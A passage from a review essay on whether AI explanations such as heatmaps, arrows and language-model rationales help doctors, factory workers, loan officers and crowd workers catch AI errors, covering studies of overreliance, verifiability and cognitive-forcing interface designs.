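The two studies differ in all these ways, so we can't tell from them which difference matters most. The radiologists also had a fairly accurate AI and a heatmap that showed them where to look, yet they overruled fewer of its mistakes. A lung lesion is harder to confirm at a glance than a missing component, which suggests that being able to see the answer matters more than being shown where to look.

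### Does expertise make a difference?

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) compared doctors with different amounts of training in reading X-rays. The participants were 106 radiologists and 117 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often have to read X-rays but have had much less training in it. Each doctor reviewed eight cases with a suggested diagnosis. In half of the cases, arrows on the X-ray pointed to the area the diagnosis was based on. The researchers analysed six of the eight cases.

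The arrows raised the accuracy of the non-radiologists by 5.7 points (p = 0.042) and that of the radiologists by 3.4 (p = 0.12). This doesn't establish that the arrows helped one group more than the other. The gains differed by only 2.3 points, and the reported statistical model had no term to test that difference. Other researchers have cited the study as showing that explanations help non-specialists and not specialists, but a significant result in one group and a non-significant one in the other don't show that the groups differ. The radiologists also had less room to improve, and on the hardest case the arrows seemed to help them substantially.

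A bigger problem is that every suggested diagnosis was correct. The researchers counted a doctor as accurate if she agreed with the advice, so a doctor who accepted every suggestion without looking at the X-rays would have scored 100%. The arrows could have raised accuracy just by making the advice more persuasive. Gaube and colleagues used only correct advice to test an ideal case, and they warn that doctors in their previous study often failed to dismiss wrong advice. A radiologist also placed the arrows, so the study tested how doctors respond to good arrows, not how good an AI's own explanations are.

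Other comparisons don't show a consistent advantage for experts. Heatmaps improved balanced accuracy on Senoner and colleagues' circuit-board task by 7.7 points among factory workers, who averaged almost 14 years' experience, and by nearly as much, 6.3 points, when the study was repeated with people recruited online. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), qualified radiographers were somewhat more accurate than students, whether the AI was right or wrong, but the difference wasn't significant.

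Expertise probably makes explanations more useful in one way and less useful in another. An expert can better judge whether a highlighted spot is a lesion, but she is also more likely to have found it already, so she has less to gain from the highlight.

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) asked 76 dermatologists to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 16 images each. The dermatologists first saw only the AI's diagnosis, and later saw an explanation as well. The explanation named visual features that dermatologists look for and marked them on the image.

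Average accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, a significant gain, but less than half an extra image judged correctly per person. Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. The size of the gain was unrelated to years of experience (correlation −0.08). An earlier study by some of the same researchers found that experienced dermatologists benefited more, but it measured experience by how often they used dermoscopy, the technique of examining skin under magnification. That may be the better measure, because a dermatologist can work for twenty years and rarely use dermoscopy.

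Each dermatologist judged the same 16 images twice, always with the explanations the second time, so the second look may have helped. Chanda and colleagues reply that doctors remember few of the medical images they have seen. But participants could have become better at using the AI or tried harder the second time. A comparison group that saw the AI's diagnosis without explanations both times would have shown how much of the 2.8-point improvement came from the explanations.

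### What other recent clinical studies found

Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies, of which 34 measured clinicians' decisions directly and 23 of those reported a benefit. But some of that benefit comes from the AI's answer rather than the explanation, because the review included comparisons with clinicians who had no AI. The studies were also small, with a median of ten clinicians, and the reviewers rated only eight of the 51 as having a low risk of bias.

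The better studies are less encouraging. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant, and when the surgeons changed their minds after seeing an explanation, 31% of the changes were for the worse. In another study, 28 clinicians saw increasingly detailed explanations of breast cancer predictions and were less accurate with the detailed explanations than with the simplest version of the AI.

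*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (2025) isolates the effect of explanations. Clinicians diagnosed genetic syndromes from photographs of faces, first alone and then with AI support. One group got the AI's predictions and their probabilities. The other also got heatmaps and scores for how much each region of the face mattered. Participants found the support useful, especially when it agreed with their own reasoning, but it had little effect on how well they diagnosed.

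Some new studies still introduce the AI and its explanations at the same time. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* (2026), 20 physicians predicted whether patients' lung cancer would be kept under control. Their accuracy rose from 57% when working alone to 65% with a model and SHAP explanations. Lung cancer specialists and other doctors both got better at recognising the patients whose disease would be controlled. This result is useful to a hospital considering buying the software, but it doesn't show how much of the gain, if any, came from the explanations.

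Only six of the 51 studies in the review were designed to test whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong answers. Two found that explanations helped, two found that they did harm, one had mixed results and one found no effect. In one of the studies that found harm, ten clinicians followed the AI 86% of the time, even on cases the researchers had chosen because the AI was wrong. The two studies that found a benefit involved only 16 and ten clinicians, and used unusual designs that showed doctors similar past cases or arguments for and against a diagnosis.

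A larger experiment, with 2,760 decisions by 92 radiologists reading mammograms, had a similar result to Jabbour's. Neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with extra details reduced the radiologists' overreliance on wrong suggestions. Ud Din and colleagues left this experiment out of their main analysis because people had designed the explanations by hand.

Doctors still want explanations. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians, and 88% agreed that an AI should explain its diagnosis. The format they liked best was a box around the abnormality with a written report. Half of them also trusted false diagnoses. The explanations didn't prevent this misplaced trust, but the survey doesn't show that they caused it.

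It is too early to say which type of explanation suits doctors best. Ud Din and colleagues favour examples, including counterfactual images, over heatmaps. But the study they call the strongest evidence for examples tested 118 people who were not medical experts, and the advantages they report are in understanding, trust and satisfaction. By contrast, *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) reports a 2024 study by Prinster and colleagues in which radiologists were more accurate when the AI marked features of the X-ray in front of them than when it compared the X-ray with typical examples.

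### Loan officers, judges and caseworkers

These results come from medicine and one factory, and nearly all concern images. Most of the lending and reoffending experiments described earlier used crowd workers, and Lakkaraju and Bastani's participants were law students. These experiments don't show what an experienced loan officer or judge, or a caseworker deciding whether to visit a family, would do with an explanation.

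The medical evidence gives some idea of what to expect from explanations in lending. Unlike a factory worker, who can see that a component is missing, a loan officer can't see from a file that an applicant will default. A chart of the points given for debt and job tenure may lead her to recheck an entry and find that it is out of date. But if the model is biased against people who have just changed jobs, nothing in the file will contradict it. She is then in much the same position as the clinicians in Jabbour's study, who could have seen that the model was relying on the wrong part of the image but had to work out for themselves what that meant.

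A loan officer also learns less from her mistakes than many doctors do. A biopsy can show within days that a dermatologist was wrong about a mole, but a loan may take years to go bad, and the officer never finds out whether the applicants she refused would have repaid. Similarly, when a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody finds out whether the defendant would have come back for trial. Long experience in these jobs may therefore not teach people when to distrust a model.

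### From vignettes to real work

The Siemens experiment most closely resembled ordinary work among the experiments with professionals. Workers judged familiar products on an interface like their usual one. They had 35 minutes for all 200 boards and spent about five seconds on each. The heatmaps helped under time pressure, although 14% of the boards were defective, more than workers would normally see.

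The medical experiments were further from practice. The doctors in Gaube and colleagues' experiment knew that no patient's treatment depended on their answers. The radiographers and students worked on their own devices and saw the images of an examination one at a time, whereas in a clinic they would compare all the views. The dermatologists in Chanda and colleagues' experiment knew nothing about the patients, and half of the lesions they saw were melanomas, while most lesions seen in a clinic are harmless. People who lack their usual information may rely on an AI more than they would at work.

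AI is also usually wrong less often in practice than in these experiments. In Jabbour's study, clinicians saw the biased model's output in three of six cases. A doctor whose AI is wrong once in 100 cases has little reason to study the hundredth heatmap after learning nothing new from the first 99. People may therefore look more vigilant in the experiments than they would be after months of using the same software.

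Fear of being sued could lead a doctor to accept more of the AI's answers or to check them more. If she overrules the AI and is wrong, she leaves a record of having ignored a warning. If she follows it and is wrong, a lawyer may ask why she didn't notice that the heatmap highlighted an irrelevant area, such as the patient's shoulder. Doctors in vignette studies can't be sued for their answers, so these studies can't show which effect is stronger.

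Only four of the studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed involved real or nearly real patients, and two of those had different results. In an emergency department, 45 physicians received AI predictions with heatmaps while reading chest X-rays for COVID-19 pneumonia, but the reviewers report that this didn't change the physicians' diagnoses. At three other centres, doctors who graded narrowed neck arteries on ultrasound videos became significantly more accurate with an explainable AI. The two studies differed in setting, specialty and the design of the explanation.

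None of the 51 studies followed clinicians over time or measured whether patients did better. Clinicians may learn what a misplaced heatmap means after seeing a few and finding out how the patients fared. They may also tire of explanations, or lose the habit of reading the X-ray themselves first. Jabbour made the faults in the explanations about as obvious as possible and clinicians still followed the model, so I expect her result to hold for doctors who are new to a system. Whether it holds after a year depends heavily on whether anyone tells them which diagnoses were wrong.

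## Do explanations written by language models help people judge their answers?

Most of the doctors and factory workers in those experiments saw heatmaps or arrows. Language models such as ChatGPT usually give a few sentences in support of an answer, whether or not the user asked for them. Suppose the bank replaces its scoring software with a language model that reads the applicant's file and produces this text: "I recommend refusing the loan. The applicant already owes a lot and has been in his job for only four months, so a small setback could leave him unable to pay." The officer can read this without training, whereas few people in Kaur and colleagues' survey could say what the numbers in a chart meant. She can also ask for three more paragraphs and get them in seconds.

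An explanation written by a language model argues for the model's answer and doesn't necessarily describe how the model arrived at it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, use "explanation" for any details that support a model's answer, without assuming the details are faithful. They think models supply these details by default because people prefer long responses and developers train models on people's preferences. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, suggest another cause. A model produces text piece by piece, so after giving an answer, it may continue with whatever words fit that answer best. These studies did not test either idea directly.

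Recent work on faithfulness gives people little reason to treat a model's explanation as a record of its computation. *State over Tokens* pointed out that even step-by-step reasoning can leave out factors that affected the answer. It is hard to say how often this happens, because researchers are still checking how reliable the tests of faithfulness are. The 2026 thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* includes a framework for checking them on step-by-step reasoning. An explanation's wording also need not reflect the model's confidence. For one physics question, Steyvers and colleagues had GPT-3.5 explain the same answer in texts that began "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am not sure". This was not a test of faithfulness, because the researchers had asked for these phrases, but a reader who saw only one of the texts could not have known that the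 phrase was requested.

### Can readers tell right answers from wrong ones?

Steyvers and colleagues gave 301 people 40 questions each and asked them to estimate, from a model's explanation, how likely its answer to each question was to be right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 had answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini had answered trivia questions. The researchers also calculated each model's internal confidence in its answers from the probabilities it assigned to possible outputs, but did not show participants these figures.

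People who read the models' ordinary explanations rated a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one 59 or 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer in 75 to 78% of such pairs. It therefore contained useful information about the models' mistakes that readers did not get from the explanations.

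In a second experiment, 179 of the participants saw explanations that varied in length and in how sure they sounded. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The briefest version, with a median of nine words, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". People were more confident in an answer when the explanation was longer, but they were no better at judging whether the answer was right. They were more confident in the right answer than the wrong one in 54 of 100 pairs with long explanations and 57 of 100 with the nine-word version. A statistical test gave moderate evidence that length made no difference to how well they judged the answers.

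People also overestimated how often the models were right, perhaps partly because of the choice of questions. The researchers chose questions that covered all levels of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right, and participants used to better performance had no way of knowing this. The choice of questions doesn't explain why people were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

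On the multiple-choice questions, participants also had to give their own answers. They picked the model's answer 82% of the time, so they were about as accurate as the model (51% for participants against 52% for the model with GPT-3.5, and 45% against 47% with PaLM2). When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were not significantly better at judging the model's answers on it.

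Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. They did this without a new experiment, by keeping only the trials in which the two happened to match. In these trials, people's estimates separated right answers from wrong ones better than they had with ordinary explanations, but their own answers were still no more accurate. Learning that an answer is doubtful helps a person little if they have no better one. The loan officer would be better off than these participants, because she can ask the applicant for documents.

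In Cohen and colleagues' small experiment, a language model's explanations helped with logic questions but not with visual puzzles, possibly because everything a reader needs to check a logical argument is on the page, which may make the answer easier to judge. Even on logic questions, people can misjudge how well they are doing. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, summarises two experiments by Fernandes and colleagues, with 246 and 452 participants, on reasoning questions in the style of the American law school admission test. In the first, people with access to a language model scored about three points above the baseline but overestimated their scores by about four points. This account is second-hand. It also concerns the use of a model as a whole, so the explanations may have had little to do with the overconfidence.

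### Following the model when it is right and when it is wrong

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowd workers to decide whether claims were true or false, rather than rate how likely an answer was to be correct. Other people had written the claims to be hard to check. One group saw only the claims. A second also saw ten Wikipedia passages for each claim, and a third instead saw a verdict and explanation that GPT-3.5-turbo had produced from the same passages. A fourth saw both the passages and the explanation. The fifth saw two texts by the model, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false.

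People judged 59% of claims correctly without help, 73% with the passages and 74% with the explanation. They took one minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half with the passages. But the model's verdict was right on only 78% of the claims, and the results were very different for the claims it got right and the claims it got wrong.

| What participants saw | Right decisions when the model's verdict was right | Right decisions when the model's verdict was wrong |
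|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

People did worse with a wrong explanation than with no help. Adding the passages raised accuracy from 35% to 43%, which was not a significant improvement, although people in that group spent 2.7 minutes on each claim and evidently read the passages.

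Showing people arguments for both sides stopped them from simply adopting a wrong verdict, but lowered their accuracy by 14 points on the claims where the ordinary explanation was right. GPT-3.5 could make a good case for either side. When the researchers asked it to support the false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in career wins, it wrote that he ranks third. When they asked it to refute the claim, it wrote that he ranks fifth, which is correct. A reader who knows nothing about baseball has no way to tell which text is right.

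Si and colleagues had no group that saw the model's verdict without the explanation, so the verdict could have caused some or all of the damage. To separate the two effects, Kim and colleagues gave 308 people difficult questions with definite answers, along with responses that the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT and Perplexity AI and attributed to an invented model called Theta. Each participant saw right and wrong answers, some with an explanation and some without. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. When they saw an explanation, people were also more confident and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question, which might have revealed an error.

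*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* centres on the same comparison. Its 320 participants saw a table of facts about an adult or a student and predicted whether the adult had a high income or the student would pass a course. All of them saw GPT-4o's prediction. Some also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation, which appeared word by word as in a chatbot. After each decision, participants learned whether they had been right.

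In this experiment, explanations made people follow the AI more often but barely changed their accuracy, which the researchers had expected to fall as the explanations became more persuasive. Only the neutral explanations significantly increased how often people followed the prediction. The extremely persuasive ones slowed people down, perhaps because readers found them suspicious. Reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as on right ones, though the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance.

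Such a change would barely affect overall accuracy. GPT-4o was right on about 70% of these cases, so if people had accepted 5 percentage points more of its predictions, whether right or wrong, their accuracy would have risen by only 2 points. An experiment of this size could easily miss an increase that small.

### Contradictions, links and documents

Some readers catch wrong explanations. In Si and colleagues' experiment, people who saw only the explanation did so most often by noticing that it contradicted itself, which accounted for 41% of their successful rejections. For example, one true claim stated that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and is buried in New York. In its explanation, GPT-3.5 labelled this claim false but then stated that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. A participant remarked that the explanation seemed to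 agree with the claim.

Kim and colleagues noticed the same cue when they watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT. In their larger experiment, people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when there was no explanation. But this result comes from only three questions, because only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. The contradictions arose by themselves, so those three questions may have differed from the other nine in other ways too.

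Kim and colleagues also tested clickable links to sources. Links increased reliance on right answers, though by less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. It is not obvious why. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), Warren, Shklovski and colleagues point out that participants opened a link only 22% to 28% of the time, and suspect that the credibility of the linked sites partly explains the effect. Kim and colleagues had also vetted the links, whereas in ordinary use language models sometimes give links that are irrelevant or lead to pages that don't exist. People who rarely open links would not notice these problems.

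Warren and colleagues put the evidence on the same screen instead. They showed 208 crowd workers eight claims each. Every claim came with a verdict from the open model Qwen2.5-14B, how certain the model was, and two documents that participants could open. The model was right on half of the claims. One group saw no further explanation, another saw reasons for the verdict, and a third saw reasons why the model was more or less certain. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. The researchers had first asked whether the claim was true or false, but in trial sessions people read the documents and paid little attention to the AI.

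| What participants saw besides the verdict | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened both documents for every claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

Explanations clearly replaced some of the reading, but they did not significantly change how often people used the model's verdicts, right or wrong. Participants said they had based their decisions on the documents more often than on anything else, and some used the explanations to check whether the model had understood the documents. One wrote that they could sometimes "spot errors in the AI's logic" by reading the explanations.

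Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations don't necessarily cause overreliance when people can see the evidence. That fits their results, but every group had the documents, so the experiment can't show that the documents prevented the overreliance other researchers found. The option to "do more research" may also have helped prevent it, because doubtful participants could avoid committing to an answer, which Si and colleagues' participants couldn't do. The researchers planned the sample to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could have missed a small one, such as the difference between 35.5% and 39.5%.

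If the language model's explanation states how much the applicant owes, the loan officer can check the figure against the bank's records in a few seconds. The statement that a small setback could leave him unable to pay sounds just as authoritative, but she can't check it that way.

### Would better models change the picture?

Most of these models are old or small by the standards of late 2026. GPT-3.5 produced Si and colleagues' explanations in the summer of 2023, and even GPT-5.1, which judged the used cars in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, is no longer among the strongest models. None of the experiments gave people both a weaker and a stronger model for the same task, so any conclusion about stronger models rests partly on inference.

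*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a capable model on hard material. Its 1,886 questions required, for example, graduate-level science, close reading of long texts or spotting deception. On the test questions used for the main comparison, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time, compared with 49.9% for the majority answer of unaided crowd workers.

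Other participants saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation, for a set of questions on which it was least confident. This raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on the questions the model got right and by a non-significant 5.3 points on those it got wrong. Participants tended to choose the answer listed first, even when the second was correct.

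Xu and colleagues describe this as overreliance. That is a little harsh, since people did no worse with help than without it on the questions the model got wrong. Those questions made up about 62% of the set, so if the 5.3-point gain on them is real, it accounts for roughly a third of the total gain. But the experiment found no reliable evidence that the help enabled people to catch the model's errors. No group saw the two answers without explanations, so how much the explanations themselves contributed is unknown.

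People might not have caught many of those errors anyway, because the questions a model gets wrong tend to be hard for people too. Across the whole test, GPT-5-mini was wrong and the unaided majority right on only 8.9% of questions, which is fewer than three in ten of the model's mistakes. In Si and colleagues' study, people without help were right on 61% of the claims that GPT-3.5 judged correctly but on only 49% of those it got wrong.

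To see what a better model might do, suppose people judge 1,000 claims and respond exactly as Si and colleagues' participants did. The left column uses the accuracy GPT-3.5 achieved, and the right column uses a hypothetical model's accuracy of 95%.

| | Model right on 780 claims | Model right on 950 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions by people with passages | 735 | 778 |
| Right decisions by people with explanations | 756 | 844 |
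| Right decisions by always agreeing with the model | 780 | 950 |
| Model's errors avoided by people with passages | 119 of 220 | 27 of 50 |
| Model's errors avoided by people with explanations | 77 of 220 | 18 of 50 |

With the better model, people given explanations would make 66 more correct decisions than people given passages, up from 21. Always agreeing with the model would do better than either, so a sensible person would gradually stop checking. But people given explanations would accept about 32 of the model's 50 remaining errors, compared with 23 for people given passages.

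Whether the passages are still worth reading depends on how much harm an error does. With GPT-3.5's accuracy, they improve results overall once accepting a wrong verdict is about 1.5 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. With the better model, it would have to be about eight times as harmful. Reading them wouldn't be worthwhile for trivia, but a missed cancer or a fraudulent payment could easily pass that threshold.

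This calculation assumes that the remaining errors would be as easy to notice as GPT-3.5's were. They would probably be harder to notice, because a better model should contradict itself less often, and contradictions were what most often revealed wrong explanations. None of these studies measured whether a better model's errors are harder to notice. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* compared newer models' explanations and prediction accuracy with GPT-4o's and found no reason to expect different results from human readers, but it did not test the new explanations on any.

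Better models could also make answers easier to judge by expressing uncertainty more accurately. Steyvers and colleagues' results suggest there is room for improvement, because the models' internal confidence was a much better guide to whether their answers were right than their prose was. But internal confidence may be least reliable where people most need it. On Xu and colleagues' questions about deception, GPT-5-mini's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

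## When do explanations help, and which designs make that more likely?

Some of what an AI tells a reader is easy to check, but some can't be checked at all. Building on this difference, *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the reader verify the AI's answer, and that most explanations don't. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) adds that people must also find the checking worth the effort.

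### Can the reader check the answer?

Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. An AI is asked whether any path leads from the entrance to the exit, and it answers yes. Without an explanation, a person can only trust the AI or solve the maze herself. If the AI also draws its path, she can confirm the answer by tracing the path and checking that it never crosses a wall. Many problems in computer science are similar, in that finding a solution can take extremely long but checking one is quick.

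Even an AI that is usually wrong can improve decisions if its explanations let people check its answers. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right only 10% of the time, but whose explanations let people see at once whether it is right. Someone who is right 80% of the time on her own would accept the AI's answer when it is correct and decide for herself otherwise, so she would be right in 10% + 0.8 × 90% = 82% of cases.

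The loan chart offers no such check. The officer can verify the sum but not the risk, because a wrong estimate leaves no visible sign in the chart comparable to a line through a wall. Chance also limits what she could verify. As Fok and Weld point out, two applicants with identical files may get the same prediction, and then one repays and the other defaults. Even with repayment records, she could only check whether 33% is a good estimate for people like this applicant.

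Highlighting text can pass this test in one task and fail it in another. If someone asks where Albert Einstein was born, and the AI answers "Ulm" and highlights a sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that says so, the reader can confirm the answer from that sentence alone. But if the AI calls a film review positive and highlights the praise for the special effects, the reader learns why the AI chose that label without learning whether it is correct, because the review may end by calling the film terrible.

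Some checks can confirm an AI's answer but can't refute it. If the AI's path through a maze crosses a wall, its argument fails, but the maze may have another way out, so the person has to start from the beginning. The explanation then helps her avoid an error but doesn't save her any time.

On this account, whether an explanation is faithful hardly matters for a single decision. Even if the AI guessed that the maze had a way out and drew the path afterwards, the path still proves that the answer is correct.

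Fok and Weld compare their claim with 29 results from earlier studies. They judge that the explanation allowed verification in five of them, and in all five, people with AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. In 21 others, they judge that the explanation did not allow verification, and people with AI did not outperform both. The remaining three are unclear because people outperformed both with an explanation, but also when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

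This pattern is weaker evidence than it appears, because Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allow verification. They put Bansal and colleagues' logic questions among those that don't, although readers have the whole argument in front of them. If readers can verify a logical argument, that experiment counts against the theory, since explanations added nothing there. If they can't, Cohen and colleagues' small experiment is hard to reconcile with the theory, since explanations helped a great deal on similar questions. The comparison also uses a demanding standard, complementary performance, so it counts the experiment on fat in photographed meals as a failure even though explanations made people more accurate.

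A later result fits the theory better. The Siemens factory workers, who could easily check the spot the heatmap marked, slightly outperformed the AI.

### Is checking worth the effort?

People don't always check what they could check. Vasconcelos and colleagues borrow an idea from behavioural economics, that people weigh the effort of a way of thinking against what they expect to gain from it. Accepting the AI's answer takes no effort. A much simplified version of their account is that checking pays when

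chance that the AI is wrong × chance that the check reveals it × cost of the mistake > effort of checking

The test of this account used mazes with four possible exits, only one of which was real. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone in trial runs (83.5%). Some participants also saw the AI's path as a highlighted line, which ran through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

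| Study | Participants | What the researchers varied | What happened to overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Size of the maze, with or without the line | The line reduced it in the largest mazes, with no clear difference in small and medium ones |
| 2 | 340 | Path drawn as a line or written out as directions | Lower with the line, in medium and large mazes |
| 3 | 286 | How visible the AI's mistake was | None at all when the line turned blue after crossing a wall |
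| 4 | 114 | Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents for each right answer | Lower with the larger bonus |
| 5 | 76 | Difficulty of the maze and of the explanation | Not the outcome here: people put a higher money value on explanations that were easier to follow or came with harder mazes |

The studies shared some participants, so the total was 731 people. In the smallest mazes, 10 squares wide, people could easily find the exit themselves, so the line saved them little effort. In the largest, 50 squares wide, following the line was far easier than searching, and it also raised accuracy, according to an unplanned analysis.

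The written directions ("left, up, right, up...") described the same path as the line, but a reader had to trace them square by square. People given these directions accepted wrong answers about as often as people given no explanation. This comparison isolates the effort of using the explanation, because the AI, its answers and the content of the explanation were the same.

The effect of the bonus fits the formula. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time, a check that never fails is worth 10 cents when a right answer pays 50 cents, and a fifth of a cent when it pays one cent. Participants in these studies typically earned 4 dollars for 20 minutes, so the first check is worth 30 seconds of their time and the second less than one second. If the AI were wrong on only one maze in 100, a check would be worth just a second and a half even when a right answer pays 50 cents.

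In the loan example, the bank may lose 5,000 euros on a bad loan, but an officer with three minutes per file loses nothing that day if she accepts a wrong recommendation. If she goes to the archive to check a debt, she falls behind. In this account, whether she checks depends on what she herself stands to gain or lose, so a bank can't assume that its officers will check carefully just because it has a lot at stake.

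Vasconcelos and colleagues chose conditions that favoured explanations. Every wrong answer came with a visible flaw that the researchers had drawn, and participants practised with feedback before the real trials. The finding that overreliance disappeared completely comes from 15 people who each saw only three wrong answers. These experiments show that explanations *can* reduce overreliance, as the title claims, but not how often a bank or hospital could create such conditions.

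### What the two accounts leave unexplained

Both accounts predict that an explanation will do little good if using it is about as hard as doing the task unaided. Many of the disappointing results fit this prediction. In Bansal and colleagues' logic questions, for instance, reading the explanation took about as much thought as reading the question.

Fok and Weld's theory is less good at explaining why explanations sometimes do harm. It implies that if an explanation doesn't make an answer easier to check, people should accept wrong answers as often as they would without it. But Kim and colleagues, among others, found that explanations made people accept more wrong answers. Fok and Weld mention that an explanation can raise trust just by being there, but this doesn't follow from their theory.

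The formula also depends on what people believe about the AI. Someone who thinks it is never wrong will see no benefit in checking it, however easy that is. Vasconcelos and colleagues deliberately told participants nothing about the AI's accuracy, so they had to guess it from their practice mazes. Neither account covers how people form such beliefs or how long they take to correct them.

Another difficulty is Johnson's experiment with the made-up bone disease, in which higher stakes led to more mistakes on the cases the AI got wrong. Perhaps participants had no good way to check a diagnosis, so trying harder was useless. That could explain why higher stakes didn't help, but not why people did worse.

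### Making people think first

If people skip the checking because it takes effort, a designer can make it harder to skip. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think* using cognitive forcing, an idea from medicine, where checklists and compulsory pauses are meant to interrupt a doctor's first impression.

In the study, 199 crowd workers saw photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with one that had few carbohydrates but a similar flavour. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested four replacements. Its explanation gave the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour for each replacement. The interface had six versions, and the last three used cognitive forcing.

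| Version | When participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation |
|---|---|
| No AI | Never |
| Explanation | Immediately |
| Uncertainty | Immediately, with the AI's confidence when it was unsure |
| On demand | After clicking a button |
| Update | After giving their own answer, which they could then change |
| Wait | After 30 seconds |

Cognitive forcing significantly reduced overreliance compared with showing the explanation immediately, but people still followed some wrong suggestions in cases where they would have done better alone. The designs that reduced overreliance most were also the ones participants liked and trusted least and found most difficult. A company that chose its interface based on users' preferences would therefore tend to pick a design that led users to accept more wrong suggestions.

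People who scored higher on need for cognition also gained more from the forcing. If the same holds at the bank, the design would give the least help to the officers most inclined to accept a recommendation without thinking about it.

Cognitive forcing led people to accept fewer of the AI's wrong answers, but *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) reports that total performance did not differ significantly between the forcing designs and the simpler ones. This is probably because forcing also made people accept fewer of the AI's right answers, as Vasconcelos and colleagues note. If the AI is right 80% of the time, rejecting one percentage point more of its right answers cancels the gain from rejecting four points more of its wrong ones. If it is right 95% of the time, the same loss cancels a gain of 19 points. Cognitive forcing therefore makes most sense where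 the AI is often wrong or where accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one.

Delaying the recommendation also takes time. If each recommendation arrived after 30 seconds, an officer with 200 files to review in a morning would spend 100 minutes waiting. The delay is meant to give her time to read the file, but she could look at her phone instead.

In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, every group that had AI help also saw an explanation. The experiment therefore shows that people make better use of an answer and explanation together when something slows them down, but it does not show that the explanation helped them once they had slowed down. A group that waited 30 seconds for a suggestion without an explanation might have done just as well.

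### Leaving part of the explanation out

A gentler way to make people think is to give them only part of an explanation. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments on this. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest route through a network in which each connection had a length. In the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. Everyone saw a suggested solution with either no explanation, a full one or a partial one. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on incorrect suggestions.

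The result is encouraging because it appeared in two quite different tasks. In both, however, a person who makes the effort can check the answer, by adding up the lengths of a route or by seeing that the verb in a sentence is wrong. To fill in the missing part of the loan chart, the officer would have to guess how many points the software had given for debt, and she would learn nothing about whether the applicant will repay.

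Vasconcelos and colleagues' third study also used an incomplete explanation, but it worked differently. The line showing the AI's path stopped where the path hit a wall, so a gap indicated a mistake. People who saw these broken lines accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw no explanation. Fok and Weld expect that a line covering 90% of a correct path would also help, because the reader would have only a short stretch left to solve. Whether an incomplete explanation helps therefore depends on which part is missing, since it can also leave out what the reader needs.

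### Evidence without a recommendation

Miller thinks the problem starts when software recommends an answer. He describes two imaginary friends with excellent judgement. Bluster always says what he thinks is right and then argues for it. Prudence asks what you are planning to do and gives you the points for and against it. Most decision software behaves like Bluster, but when Miller surveyed an audience of more than 100 people, all but three preferred Prudence.

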